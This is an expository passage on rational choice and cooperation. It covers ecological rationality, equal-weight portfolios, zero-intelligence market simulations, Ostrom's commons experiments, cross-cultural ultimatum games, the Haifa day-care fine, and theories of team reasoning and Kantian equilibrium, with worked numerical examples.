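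In *Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment* (1956), Simon imagined an animal that wanders at random until it sees food, then goes and eats it. Suppose 1 point in 10,000 holds food, ten paths lead from every point, and the animal sees three moves ahead. Each move then brings 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 new points into view. If the animal must see food within 100 moves or starve, its chance of starving before the next meal is 0.9999^100,000, or about 1 in 22,000. If food is ten times rarer, an animal following the same rule has a 37% chance of starving. Simon also argued that in a favorable enough environment, an animal could meet several needs without a utility function to weigh them against each other.

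The German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues developed this idea in the 1990s. They call a rule of thumb ecologically rational to the degree that it is "adapted to the structure of an environment", so the same rule can be rational in one place and foolish in another. In his Nobel lecture, *Constructivist and Ecological Rationality in Economics* (2002), the American economist Vernon Smith extended the phrase to customs and markets that work well although nobody designed them. One example is the network of hub airports that American airlines built after deregulation, which he says nobody had predicted. Smith contrasted these with "constructivist" arrangements, which people work out in advance by reasoning. He thought undesigned institutions must tend to serve the people whose dealings created them. That is too hopeful as a general rule, since an institution may also last because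 it serves a powerful few.

### Equal shares

Investment offers a test of Gigerenzer's version. An investor who follows the method Harry Markowitz published in 1952 estimates each fund's average return and how the returns vary together, then calculates the mix with the best balance of return and risk. A much simpler rule, 1/N, divides the money equally among the N funds. *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2009) compared this rule with 14 optimising models on seven sets of data. No model was consistently better than 1/N in the return for the risk taken, the safe return that would be worth as much to the investor, or the amount of trading required.

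Errors in their estimates make the optimising models less reliable. If a fund's yearly returns typically differ from their average by 20 percentage points, ten years of data leave a typical error of 20/√10, or about 6 points, in the estimated average. The true average returns of share funds often differ by less than that, so the calculation puts most of the money into whichever fund was recently lucky. DeMiguel and colleagues estimated that with 50 funds the standard method would need about 6,000 months of data to beat splitting the money equally.

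Gigerenzer has emphasised those 500 years, but Collins, in *The 1/N portfolio versus the optimal strategy*, warns that the research behind the story is messier. Kritzman, Page and Turkington (2010), in *In Defense of Optimization*, replied that equal shares had won only because the optimisers estimated returns from short recent periods, which often gave implausible figures. They found that optimised portfolios usually did better when the estimates drew on longer records. Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The Equally Weighted Portfolio Still Remains a Challenging Benchmark*, replicated the original comparison and found that equal shares were still hard to beat. Yuan and Zhou (2024), in *Why Naive 1/N Diversification Is Not So Naive*, worked out that equal shares become optimal as the number of funds grows, if one common factor drives all returns and investors can diversify away the remaining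 risk. With few funds, an investor can do better by mixing equal shares with an estimated portfolio.

These studies test investment rules rather than investors, so they bear on how to advise people and are not evidence against the model's descriptions of individuals or its predictions about groups. They do not refute the axioms as a basis for advice either, because someone who maximised expected utility and allowed for errors in her estimates might also divide her money equally among the assets. She would go wrong if she treated the estimates as known, which is an example of Savage's problem of choosing the wrong small world.

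### Traders without a strategy

Smith's own experiments concerned markets. In a double auction, buyers call out bids, sellers call out asking prices, and a trade takes place when a bid meets an asking price. Since 1962 Smith and others have found that prices in such auctions quickly approach the level at which supply equals demand. Smith reports that three or four buyers and as many sellers are enough, even if each knows only what the good is worth to himself. Economists had derived this equilibrium from the assumption that traders maximise their gains.

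In 1993 Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder published simulations with traders that maximised nothing. According to Sunder (2022), in *The Importance of Structural Rationality*, the work grew out of a course at Carnegie Mellon University in which students wrote trading programs and asked their teachers to enter one too. The teachers' one-line program had each seller ask a random price between its cost and $200, and each buyer bid a random price between zero and the good's value to it. Six buyers and six sellers, with no memory or learning, achieved about 99% of the possible gains from trade, much the same as students trading by hand. Gode and Sunder spent months looking for a bug that would explain this. Ladley (2012), in *Zero intelligence in economics and finance*, reports that when they let the programs trade at a loss, the programs achieved around 90% or less of the possible gains and prices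 no longer converged.

A simple example shows how the rules of an auction can replace skill. Suppose one seller has a cost of 0, one buyer has a value of 100, and each names a random price between 0 and 100. They trade if the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's ask. This happens half the time, so a single round yields half of the possible gain on average. If they can keep trying, they trade within five rounds 97% of the time.

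The remaining danger is that the good goes to the wrong buyer. Suppose it goes to the highest bidder, and that a crowd of other buyers value it at less than 100. One of the crowd will always bid close to the crowd's full value, and the first buyer loses whenever her random bid is lower:

| Value to each of the crowd | Chance that the first buyer loses | Gain lost when she does | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
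| 10 | 10% | 90 | 9 |
| 50 | 50% | 50 | 25 |
| 90 | 90% | 10 | 9 |

The less a buyer wants the good compared with the buyer who wants it most, the less often they win it, so large losses are rare and the average loss never exceeds a quarter. When sellers also name prices, Sunder puts efficiency at 81% in the worst case.

Later work showed how much the result depends on details. Cliff and Bruten (1997), in *Zero is Not Enough*, found that when supply and demand are asymmetric, random traders' average price can differ considerably from the equilibrium price, by an amount that can be calculated in advance. Traders with a simple ability to learn came much closer to the human data. *Allocative Efficiency and Traders’ Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior* traces the high efficiency to an unnoticed rule of the simulated market, under which each trade cancelled all outstanding bids and asks.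 Efficiency falls when traders operate in several linked markets.

Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency* (2021), went further and denied that prices converge at all with random traders. In their comparison, the median standard deviation of prices was 8.53 with random traders and 1.70 with people. They also objected to Gode and Sunder's description of the no-loss limit as a budget constraint that the market imposes. To impose it, the organisers would have to find out what the good was worth to each buyer and confiscate any money she had above that amount. A buyer who never pays more than a good is worth to her is already acting somewhat rationally. Sunder now concedes that the limit is a weak form of individual rationality, though he thinks it almost indistinguishable from a budget constraint.

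Some markets also need participants to act strategically. Smith describes an experiment, run after California's electricity crisis, in which five people sold wholesale power. When robot buyers revealed all their demand, prices were volatile and far above the competitive level. Prices came close to that level when the buyers were four people who could refuse to buy up to 16% of peak demand.

Real stock exchanges show some of the same regularities as random trading. In *The predictive power of zero intelligence in financial markets*, Farmer, Patelli and Zovko (2005) tested a model of random orders on data from the London Stock Exchange. Given the rate at which orders arrived, the model accounted for 96% of the variation in the gap between the best buying and selling prices across 11 stocks.

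These results remove an argument for the model as a description of traders, since an economist can no longer infer from an efficient market that the people in it maximise. They don't refute that description, because they come from programs rather than people. Nor do they count against the model's predictions about groups, which hold up better than its authors had reason to expect.

### Predicting a market without describing a mind

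The philosopher Debra Satz and the political scientist John Ferejohn gave a general account of such cases in *Rational Choice and Social Theory* (1994), arguing that rational choice theory explains best where circumstances constrain people most. A firm in a competitive industry must keep its costs down or go bankrupt, so an economist can predict what the surviving firms will do without knowing what their managers think. Consumers face no comparable pressure, because a shopper who overlooks the best offer is not driven out of the market. Satz and Ferejohn thought this was why economists had explained firms more successfully than consumers. They drew a similar contrast between political parties, which must win votes to survive, and voters. In such explanations, the preference for profit or votes belongs to a position, and whoever holds the position has to act on it.

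Budget constraints can make demand fall as prices rise, as textbooks predict, even when consumers have no preferences. In 1962 Gary Becker considered consumers who choose at random among the bundles they can afford. Suppose they each have £12 to spend on bread and milk, both at £1. If every way of spending the whole sum is equally likely, they buy six loaves on average. If bread rises to £2, the average falls to three.

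Becker's example also suggests an objection to Satz and Ferejohn. If the constraints explain the behavior, the assumption of rationality may be unnecessary. They could reply that an economist needs it to identify which conduct will survive, since firms that set their output at random would soon fail. This reply holds only where failure is a threat. A protected monopoly can waste money for decades, and an economist who wants to predict its behavior has to learn something about the people who run it.

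Satz and Ferejohn's argument implies that the theory should predict behavior less accurately when rules leave people more freedom. The evidence in Smith's lecture mostly fits this. The theory predicted behavior well in markets for ordinary goods, but in many two-person games about half of the players took the risk of cooperating, even with an anonymous stranger. Asset markets fit less well, since people often earned less in them than the theory predicts, despite the rules of the exchange.

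### Talk and fines in the commons

The American political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied common-pool resources, such as fisheries, pastures and irrigation water. It is hard to keep people from using such a resource, and whatever one user takes is lost to the rest. In *Covenants With and Without a Sword* (1992), Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner gave groups of eight students a laboratory version of a common-pool resource. In each round, every student divided tokens between a safe investment, which paid 5 units per token, and a shared pool, which paid 23 − X/4 units per token, where X was the total number of tokens in the pool.

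The pool has the same structure as the lake with five users. The group earns most with 36 tokens in the pool, when each token pays 14. But if seven students put in 8 tokens each, the eighth also does best by putting in 8, which brings the total to 64 and lowers the payment per token to 7. The group's gain over the safe investment is then 64 × 2 = 128, about 39% of the maximum of 36 × 9 = 324.

Some groups could talk between rounds, though nobody enforced their agreements. In others, a student could pay a fee to have another student fined. Standard theory predicts that neither would help. In the last round a selfish student has no reason to keep a promise or to pay for punishing anyone, so in the round before she has nothing to gain by cooperation, and the same reasoning runs back to the start. With 25 tokens per student in each round, the groups obtained these average shares of the possible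 gain:

| What the group could do | Before fees and fines | After fees and fines |
|---|---|---|
| Neither talk nor fine | 21% | 21% |
| Fine only | 37% | 9% |
| Talk once | 55% | 55% |
| Talk repeatedly | 73% | 73% |
| Talk once and fine, under rules the experimenters set | 85% | 67% |
| Talk once and fine, under rules the group chose | 93% | 90% |

When groups could fine but not talk, fining helped the pool but cost more than it gained. The result in the last row is the most striking, though groups that voted to have fines may already have been more willing to cooperate.

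The theory correctly predicted overuse in groups that could neither talk nor fine each other, but it understated how bad the overuse would be. In a version with fewer tokens, the total came close to the predicted 64, although individual students seldom chose the predicted 8. Once students could talk, the theory predicted neither the total nor individual choices correctly. The error lies in the assumption that a student cares only about her own earnings, not in the axioms, since a student who dislikes breaking her word may still have consistent preferences.

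Ostrom had found similar behaviour outside the laboratory. *Governing the Commons* (1990) describes the Swiss village of Törbel, where a rule recorded in 1517 forbade anyone to send more cows to the summer pasture than he could feed over the winter. At Alanya in Turkey, fishermen drew lots for the best fishing spots and moved one spot along each day. A man who took someone else's spot would meet its rightful user there, so the system needed few guards. Ostrom concluded that lasting arrangements tend to have clear boundaries, rules that suit local conditions, users who help to make the rules, monitors who answer to the users, and penalties that start small.

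She also described failures, including other Turkish fisheries, so she did not claim that communities always manage their resources well. Her cases were not a random sample, and a village that has cooperated for centuries may differ from others in ways that no list of rules captures. The experiments cover part of this gap, because the experimenters decided which groups could talk. (Researchers have since repeated experiments of this kind with language models in place of students.)

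### Offers in fifteen societies

The students in Ostrom's experiments all came from one country. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich led a team, including Samuel Bowles, that took the ultimatum game to fifteen small societies of hunters, herders, farmers and others. In this game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, which in most of these places was at least a day's wage. If the second player accepts, both get their shares, and if he refuses, both get nothing. If both players care only about money, the second accepts any positive amount, and the first, knowing this, offers as little as possible.

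In its reports of 2001 and 2005, the team found no society that behaved this way. Average offers ranged from 26% of the sum among the Machiguenga of Peru to 58% among the whalers of Lamalera in Indonesia, compared with about 44% in industrial countries. The Machiguenga almost never refused a low offer. Among the Au and the Gnau of New Guinea, responders refused some offers of more than half, perhaps because accepting a large gift there creates an obligation to repay it.

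High offers alone do not prove that people are generous. If a responder will accept 20% of the money with a probability of 0.4 and 40% with a probability of 0.95, a selfish proposer will offer 40%, because she expects to keep 80 × 0.4 = 32% of the money from the low offer and 60 × 0.95 = 57% from the high one. Refusals are better evidence that people pursue ends other than income, because a responder who turns down a stranger's offer in a single game gives up money. In several of the societies, proposers also offered more than the amount that would have earned them the most.

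The team ranked the societies by how much people traded in markets and by how much they gained from working with others outside the family. Machiguenga families, for example, work mostly on their own, while families in Lamalera have to work together to catch a whale. Offers were higher in societies that ranked higher on either measure, and in the 2001 analysis the two measures explained about two-thirds of the variation in average offers. The link with markets fits poorly with the expectation that trade makes people selfish, and with a crude reading of Wicksteed's non-tuism, because the people with the most practice in exchange took more account of the other party.

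But fifteen societies is a small sample, and the first rankings relied on the anthropologists' judgment. A 2010 study instead measured how much of their food people bought, and again found that market exchange was associated with more equal offers. Within each society, however, people who traded more did not reliably offer more. This fits the idea that offers follow local norms rather than personal experience of trade. The results do not show whether markets create those norms or fair-minded societies find it easier to trade.

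These results are strong evidence against the view that individuals are selfish, and against Stigler and Becker's claim that tastes are much alike everywhere. Predictions that assume selfishness also fail for groups. How a society makes its living is a better predictor of how its members behave as a group.

### A fine for late parents

In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied how people react when a familiar institution changes. They observed ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks. Parents were supposed to collect their children by four o'clock. After four weeks, six of the centres began to charge 10 shekels, then less than $3, for each child whose parents came more than ten minutes late. The other four changed nothing. Late arrivals at the six centres roughly doubled over the following weeks, and stayed high after the centres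 dropped the fine.

Raising the price of an action should make it less common, if nothing else changes. Many readers concluded from the rise in late pickups that the fine had changed the parents' motives. Suppose an extra half hour at work is worth 15 shekels to a mother, and she would pay 20 to avoid the guilt of keeping the teacher waiting. She arrives on time. Once there is a fine of 10, she thinks of lateness as a service she pays for, feels no guilt, and comes late because the half hour is worth more to her than the fine. After the fine ends, the guilt does not return, so she keeps coming late.

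Gneezy and Rustichini offered another explanation, in which the parents' preferences never change. Before the fine, the mother may have feared that the centre would do something unpleasant if she were late too often, and she may have considered this risk as bad as a charge of 20 shekels. She learns from the fine that the centre will do nothing worse than charge her 10, and she remembers this after the centre drops the fine. The numbers and her behaviour are the same under both explanations.

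Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole later developed models of this second kind of explanation, in which rewards and penalties discourage people because the choice of an incentive reveals something about the person who sets it. Researchers cannot separate the two explanations by observing lateness alone. They might do so by choosing the fine by lot in front of the parents, so that the parents could infer nothing about the owner from it, or by asking the parents beforehand what they expected to happen if they were late.

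The study is also a poor basis for a general rule against fines, because it covers only ten centres and one very small penalty. A fine of 30 shekels would have kept the imaginary mother punctual on either account. In 2002 Ireland put a charge of 15 cents on plastic shopping bags, and their use fell by around 90%. The Haifa result does count against the prediction that a group will do less of something whenever its price goes up. It remains undecided whether the result also counts against describing each parent as having fixed preferences.

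### Did the preferences change?

Bowles had already argued in his survey *Endogenous Preferences* (1998) that markets and other institutions shape what people want. Institutions affect how people understand a situation, whether they do a task for its own sake or for pay, which norms they benefit from following, what skills they acquire at work, and how they raise their children. His evidence included work by the sociologists Melvin Kohn and Carmi Schooler, who followed a sample of American men for ten years. Men whose jobs let them direct their own work came to value self-direction more, and men in such jobs also wanted it more for their children.

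To show that an institution has changed someone's preferences, as Bowles claims, we need to find that they behave differently afterwards in the same situation, with the same options and beliefs. If a woman drives more slowly where there are speed cameras, the cameras may have changed only her situation.

Economists who prefer to keep preferences fixed can answer much of the evidence by arguing that institutions can change people's behaviour without changing their preferences. In 1999 Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed that many people care about equality as well as money. In a simple version, a responder's utility is her own share minus the amount by which the proposer gets more than she does. If he offers her 3 out of 10, her utility is 3 − (7 − 3) = −1, and she refuses. If he offers 4, it is 4 − (6 − 4) = 2, and she accepts. Now suppose she is one of many sellers competing for a single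 customer. If she holds out for a fair price, another seller will undercut her and the result will be just as unequal, so she competes as hard as an egoist would.

Ostrom's experiments fit this account well. If some students are willing to restrain themselves provided that others do, talk can change what they expect of each other without changing what they want. The parents in Haifa may have learned something about the owner. The results from the fifteen societies are harder to explain, because the Machiguenga accepted offers that people elsewhere refuse in the same game. A defender of fixed preferences can say that people understood the game as different situations. The Orma of Kenya, for instance, recognised a related game as a *harambee*, their customary collection for a school or a road. The defender can also assume that the average dislike of inequality differs between societies, but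 then needs to explain why. Bowles's explanation is that economic institutions shape preferences.

Smith disliked this way of saving the theory because once economists treat utilities as the ultimate given, "the conversation stops". He preferred to explain cooperation by norms of trust and reciprocity, an explanation that suggests new experiments. He also cited a study by Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and Kevin McCabe in which people's measured aversion to risk varied with the type of market used to measure it. This is a problem for anyone who regards attitude to risk as a fixed trait, though it may show only that the measurements are bad.

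Better evidence for Bowles comes from people who lived for a long time under different institutions and then came under the same ones. Alberto Alesina and Nicola Fuchs-Schündeln compared East and West Germans after reunification in 1990. After allowing for income and similar differences, they found that East Germans were still more likely to think the state should provide for people who are ill, old or out of work. Older East Germans, who had spent more years under communism, differed most from westerners. The gap was closing at a rate that would remove it in 20 to 40 years. As in Norgaard's pesticide example, an economist can ignore such a slow change when studying a single year, but not when comparing communism with capitalism.

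## Theories of agents who reason as a group, 1986 to 2019

Bowles attributed cooperation to institutions that change preferences, and Fehr and Schmidt attributed it to preferences that were already unselfish. In both accounts, each person takes the behaviour of others as given and chooses what she likes best. The American economist John Roemer found such explanations unsatisfying in *How we cooperate … perhaps* (2015). He suggested that people who cooperate may have ordinary preferences but use a different method of choosing. Gauthier had proposed one such method in 1986, and the British economists Robert Sugden and Michael Bacharach developed another in the 1990s.

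### Gauthier's constrained maximisers

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier compared two dispositions. A straightforward maximiser does whatever is best for her, given what she expects others to do. A constrained maximiser does her part in a joint plan that benefits everyone, provided she expects the others to do theirs. Otherwise, she behaves like a straightforward maximiser. Sugden explains in *On David Gauthier's Theories of Coordination and Cooperation* that the plan need not come from an actual agreement. Constrained maximisers who cannot talk follow the plan they would have agreed on if they had bargained rationally and been able to sign binding contracts. The five identical users of the lake would presumably have agreed to take 1.2 each.

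Gauthier argued that a self-interested person would choose to be a constrained maximiser if people could read one another's dispositions well enough. Suppose that strangers meet in pairs to play a prisoner's dilemma. Both earn 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they do not, and someone who cheats a cooperator earns 3 and leaves the other with 0. Let r be the share of constrained maximisers in the population, p the chance that two of them recognise each other and cooperate, and q the chance that a straightforward maximiser fools one of them. In all other meetings nobody cooperates. The average earnings are then:

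- Constrained maximiser: 1 + rp − (1 − r)q
- Straightforward maximiser: 1 + 2rq

If p is 0.8 and q is 0.2, constrained maximisers do better than straightforward ones when they make up more than a third of the population. If they make up half, a constrained maximiser earns 1.3 on average and a straightforward one 1.2. If they make up a quarter, the constrained maximiser earns 1.05 and the straightforward one 1.10. Gauthier accepted that constrained maximisers would do worse in a world of "Fooles", his name for straightforward maximisers, but he thought that most of us do not live in such a world.

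The English game theorist Ken Binmore (2006) calls the idea that people reliably signal their dispositions the "Transparent Disposition Fallacy", and adds that Darwin had already considered and rejected it. The case for constrained maximisation depends heavily on this idea. Straightforward maximisers benefit from looking trustworthy, so they have a reason to practise doing so. If they learn to fool people 40% of the time instead of 20%, constrained maximisers no longer do better than they do, whatever the share of each in the population.

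Some evidence suggests that people can predict each other's choices a little. In 1993 the economist Robert Frank and colleagues reported that students who had talked for half an hour guessed one another's choices in a prisoner's dilemma better than chance, though with many mistakes. In the example, a constrained maximiser in a population divided equally needs p to be more than three times q. The talk may also have changed what the students meant to do, as it did in Ostrom's experiments, rather than only revealing it.

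Some critics, including, according to Sugden, Binmore, have also objected that Gauthier contradicts the logic of game theory. They argue that if a player's payoffs record what she would choose in the game, a person who cooperates cannot have been in a prisoner's dilemma. Sugden replies that we can define payoffs by what she would choose if she alone decided the outcome. She may then prefer earning 3 to earning 2, and it remains open whether she should cheat to get the 3. This answers the charge of contradiction but does not solve the problem of how people recognise each other.

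### High and Low

Team reasoning began with a simpler puzzle, in which nobody has a reason to cheat. Two players each choose High or Low without talking. If both choose High, they get 2 each. If both choose Low, they get 1 each, and if they choose differently, they get nothing. Almost everyone thinks both should choose High, but the usual theory of rational choice does not imply this.

A player who follows that theory asks what is best given what the other will do. Her expected payoff from High is twice the probability that he chooses High, and from Low it is the probability that he chooses Low, so High is better if she thinks he will choose it with a probability above one third. But he is also rational, and what he should do depends on what he expects of her. If each expects the other to choose High, both choose it and both expectations are correct. The same is true of Low, so both matches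 are Nash equilibria. *Team Reasoning* notes a third equilibrium, in which each plays High with a probability of one third.

Making the players generous does not help. If each cares about the sum of their earnings, matching on High is worth 4 to each and matching on Low is worth 2. Both matches are still equilibria, and each player should still choose High only if the chance that the other will do so exceeds one third. The philosopher David Hodgson made this point in 1967 about utilitarians who each try to do the most good by their own actions. On the lake, a shared wish for the highest joint earnings does end the overfishing, although users who cannot talk may still struggle to guess how much the others will leave for them.

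Sugden illustrates the difficulty with two footballers. One must pass the ball left or right, and the other must run left or right to meet it. They have a 10% chance of scoring if both go left, an 11% chance if both go right, and no chance otherwise. The day before the match, their coach tells them both to go right. The passer objects that right is a good move for him only if his teammate also goes right, and that the coach has given the teammate no more reason to do so than he has given the passer. The coach has told them what they should do as a pair, but the passer is still asking what he should do given what his teammate will do.

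*What Is Team Reasoning?*, a set of online lecture notes from Philosophical Issues in Behavioural Science, describes Bacharach's team reasoner as someone who works out the best feasible combination of actions for all the members and then does her own part in it. In the game of High and Low, the best combination is plainly for both players to choose High. Gold and Sugden, in *Theories of Team Agency*, distinguish team reasoning from altruism. An altruist has preferences about what happens to other people, but they are still her preferences, and she still chooses alone. A team reasoner may be selfish outside the team, as a footballer may want the goal only for his bonus.

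Gauthier thought that the game needed no new kind of reasoning. In 1975 he proposed adding to the ordinary theory the principle that if one equilibrium is better for everybody than all the others, each player should do her part in it. Sugden objects that this principle is guidance for the players as a group on how to do well. An individual maximiser has a reason to follow it only if she expects the other player to follow it, and the ordinary theory could not supply that expectation. Sugden argues that Gauthier should have applied constrained maximisation here too. He reads constrained maximisation as a form of team reasoning in which the members choose their plan by imagined bargaining instead of by a common goal.

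### Ten, or two or three?

People may choose High without reasoning as a team. In cognitive hierarchy theory, each player assumes that the others think less deeply than she does. The shallowest players choose at random or pick whichever option stands out, the next ones choose the best reply to that, and so on. Against someone who chooses at random, High earns an average of 1 and Low earns 0.5, so High is the best reply.

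In *Explaining Focal Points*, Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues (2010) tested team reasoning against cognitive hierarchy theory in games where people had to make the same choice without talking. One experiment strongly supported team reasoning and the other supported cognitive hierarchy theory, so the researchers concluded that how people reason depends on the context. In one game, the options were Ford, Ferrari, Porsche and Jaguar, and the most common choice was Ford. A team reasoner might pick Ford because it is the only ordinary brand, but so might someone who expects the other player to choose at random between "the ordinary one" and "one of the luxury ones".

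Bardsley and Ule (2017), in *Focal Points Revisited*, used a game that distinguishes the two explanations more clearly. Two players each choose a whole number from 1 to 10. If they match, each wins that number; otherwise, each loses the larger number. The pair does best if both choose 10. But 10 is a bad reply to a random choice, because it wins 10 one time in ten and loses 10 the other nine times, for an average loss of 8. The best replies are 2 and 3, with an average loss of 5.2.

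Of 44 students in Amsterdam, 64% chose 10 and only 7% chose 2 or 3. When a computer chose at random on the other person's behalf, only six of the same students chose 10. Most were therefore not treating a human partner as a random device. They were not very good at replying to a random device, since their most common choice against the computer was 1, which is slightly worse than 2.

In a second experiment, Bardsley and Ule made people do arithmetic to find the best number. In one version, a match on a prime number paid its full value and a match on any other number paid half, so the best choice for the pair was 7. They expected people to doubt their partners' mathematics and choose small numbers instead. Between 46% and 50% still made the choice that was best for the pair. Some students chose differently when a computer was sure to pick the best number. These students mostly chose lower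 numbers with a human partner, so doubt about other people did have some influence.

These results are good evidence against only one rival of team reasoning, and in only one type of game. About a third of the students in the first experiment chose neither as a team reasoner would nor as cognitive hierarchy theory predicts. The players' interests also coincided completely, whereas each user of the lake gains by not cooperating. Ostrom's students faced that temptation, and restrained themselves much more when they could talk. Talking may have led them to ask what "we" should do, but they may also have disliked breaking promises, and the results do not distinguish between these explanations.

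### Kantian equilibrium on the lake

In Roemer's account, when a person fishing the lake considers changing her catch, she supposes that everyone else changes theirs in the same way. This resembles Immanuel Kant's test of asking what would happen if everybody acted as you do, but it is self-interested, because she asks only whether the general change would be good for her. Roemer (2010), in *Kantian Equilibrium*, defines such an equilibrium as a set of choices that no player would want everybody to multiply by the same factor.

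On the lake, a user who takes x earns x(12 − X), where X is the total catch. If everyone multiplies their catch by s, she earns

sx(12 − sX)

The rate at which this changes with s is x(12 − 2sX). She is content with the present catches, where s = 1, only if this rate is zero:

x(12 − 2X) = 0

If she takes any fish, 12 − 2X must be 0, so X is 6. Every user reaches the same condition whatever her own share, and a total of 6 maximizes the group's earnings. In the ordinary equilibrium the total was 10. According to Roemer (2018), the contrast holds for a wide class of games in which each player's action always harms the others or always helps them. If the payoffs vary smoothly and no player is at the limit of what she can do, the Nash equilibrium of such a game is always inefficient.

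The condition fixes the total but not how it is divided. All five users may take 1.2 and earn 7.2 each, or one may take 4 and the others 0.5 each, since the total is still 6. In the second case, the first user earns 24 and the others earn 3 each, less than the 4 they earned when everyone overfished. This outcome is efficient, since nobody can gain unless somebody loses, but four of the five would prefer the old equilibrium. The condition is met even when nobody fishes, because multiplying zero by any factor still gives zero.

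The division is open partly because fishing on this lake takes no effort. Suppose instead that catching x takes four users x²/2 in effort, but takes an older user twice as much, x². If everyone fishes, the only division that meets the condition is then 1.2 for each of the four and 0.6 for the older user. This example also shows why Roemer used proportional changes. If each user had to name one catch for everybody, the four would name about 1.09 and the older user would name 1, so no catch would suit them all.

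The outcome depends heavily on what counts as changing "in the same way". Roemer also defined an additive version, in which everyone adds or subtracts the same amount. On the original lake, where fishing is free, this version allows only one outcome, in which each user takes 1.2. So a person who accepts Kant's test must still choose between equal amounts, which here give an equal division, and equal proportions, which may give a very unequal one. Self-interest will not settle the choice for the group, because the user who takes 4 prefers proportions and the others prefer amounts.

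### When one user does not join in

All these theories give good results if everyone follows them. Suppose instead that only some of the five users reason as a team. The team members choose the joint catch that brings the team the most, and divide it equally. Each outsider chooses what is best for himself, and everyone correctly predicts what the others will do.

| Size of the team | Team's joint catch | Catch of each outsider | Earnings of each team member | Earnings of each outsider |
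|---|---|---|---|---|
| No team | – | 2 | – | 4 |
| 2 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.88 | 5.76 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| 5 | 6 | – | 7.2 | – |

A team of two or three earns less than its members did separately, because the outsiders catch much of the fish the team leaves. A team of four breaks even, while the lone outsider earns four times as much as before. A team gains only if all five join.

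The four do even worse if they count the outsider as one of "us". They then want to maximize the combined earnings of all five, which requires a total catch of 6. But whenever they take anything, the outsider's best reply brings the total above 6, so they cut back and he takes more, until they take nothing and he takes 6. This outcome is efficient and earns him 36. Kantian users who imagine him scaling his catch along with theirs reach the same outcome.

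Gauthier's theory avoids this result because a constrained maximiser withdraws when she expects others not to do their part. If the four know about the fifth, they go back to taking 2 each. But one stubborn user, or merely a rumour of one, may be enough to end cooperation among the rest. Team reasoning can also be conditional. Bacharach allowed for the chance that some members would fail to think as a team, and Sugden required some assurance that the others would play their parts. With enough doubt about the others, such a reasoner may act almost as the ordinary advice recommends.

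### Who belongs to "us"

In Gauthier's theory, "we" are the people who can gain by bargaining with one another. This definition is clear, but harsh on those with nothing to offer. Gauthier accepted that animals and the unborn fall outside a morality based on mutual benefit. Feminist critics would add that people can bargain only after years of care from others, much of which they could not have bargained for.

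Sugden and Bacharach gave psychological answers. Philosophical Issues in Behavioural Science quotes Sugden's view that a team exists to the extent that its members think of themselves as members. Bacharach thought that the way people frame a situation can lead them to identify with a group. Bardsley and Ule suggest that a shared fate may be enough, since the partners in their games always won or lost together. These answers help predict behaviour but are less useful to a person who wonders whether she ought to join. If the fifth user does not think of himself as one of the team, the psychological account correctly implies that he is not a member, but it gives him no reason to become one.

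For Roemer, "everybody" means all the players of the game, so the answer depends on who defines the game. The figures for the lake could also describe five firms that sell a product at a price of 12 minus their total output. If the firms compete in the ordinary way, the price is 2, and if they reason as a group, it is 6. The higher price is efficient for the firms, which earn more, but their customers would call the arrangement a cartel. An ecological critic could likewise object to fishermen who divide the catch perfectly among themselves but leave no fish for the otters.

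It is also unclear how far any of these theories does away with the separate chooser. Gauthier keeps this chooser, who picks her disposition by ordinary expected utility, with her own interests in view, and only then stops calculating case by case. Roemer leaves the individual's preferences as they were and changes what she supposes when she compares her options. Each of his Kantians still wants the most for herself. Both theories change the individual's rule for choosing but leave her interests as separate as economists had assumed.

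Team reasoning changes more, because the group's goal determines the choice, and Gold and Sugden say that on this view teams can count as agents. Each individual must still work out the team's plan and carry out her part herself. She may also be able to leave the team. A feminist philosopher might ask whether she can, since the deferential wife may sincerely ask "What should we do?" and always settle on what suits her husband. Team reasoning protects against this only if the team's goal gives proper weight to each member.

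### The reply from repeated games

Many economists think none of this is necessary, because people who meet repeatedly can cooperate for ordinary selfish reasons. Suppose the five users fish the lake every season, and each takes 1.2 until someone takes more, after which they all take 2 every season. A user earns 7.2 a season by keeping to this arrangement, whereas breaking it earns her 12.96 once and 4 in each later season.

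Let d be the weight she gives to next season's earnings compared with this season's, which is lower if she is impatient or thinks the fishing may end. Restraint is at least as good for her if

7.2 / (1 − d) ≥ 12.96 + 4d / (1 − d)

This holds when d is about 0.64 or more, so a user who gives next season only half the weight of this one would break the arrangement. The threat is believable because taking 2 each is a Nash equilibrium, so nobody gains by refusing to carry it out. Users may also sign a contract. If a court fines anyone who takes more than 1.2, and the fine exceeds the 5.76 she could gain, restraint is her better choice even in a single season.

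Binmore preferred explanations of this kind, which need no special disposition. He criticized Gauthier but shared some of Gauthier's ambition. In *Social Contract II* (Binmore 1988), he set out to defend a version of John Rawls's egalitarian conclusions for agents constrained "only by rational self-interest". On this approach, people keep a social contract because each does best by keeping it while the others do, and nobody has to judge anyone else's character.

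The reply works well for a place like Alanya, where the fishermen would soon notice a cheat. It works less well where users cannot see who took too much, or where they know which season will be the last. In the last season, a straightforward maximiser overfishes and a constrained maximiser who trusts the others does not. Contracts need a court, which somebody has to pay for. The students in Ostrom's experiments kept many of their agreements although nobody enforced them and they knew that the experiment would end. An economist can answer that people bring habits into the laboratory from repeated dealings elsewhere. That is plausible, but it explains the students' behaviour by habit, not by a calculation that fits the game they are playing.

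Roemer points out that games with many stages usually have many Nash equilibria, and the cooperative one is only one of them. Five users who take 2 each in every season, whatever happened before, are also in equilibrium. If all of them are patient, restraint is better for everyone, but each should practise it only if she expects the others to, so they face a version of the choice between High and Low. Repetition can explain how selfish users could keep an agreement once they expect it to hold. Economists who rely on it still need something such as talk, custom or team reasoning to explain why the users come to expect restraint rather than overfishing.

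## The dispute over true preferences in welfare economics, 2003 to 2022

On the lake, each user's preferences stay the same whatever the others do, so it is clear which outcomes are better for her. Economists need the same stability when they apply consumer sovereignty, which means judging welfare by people's own preferences. Behavioural economists, who use psychological experiments to study economic choices, have found many cases in which preferences are not stable.

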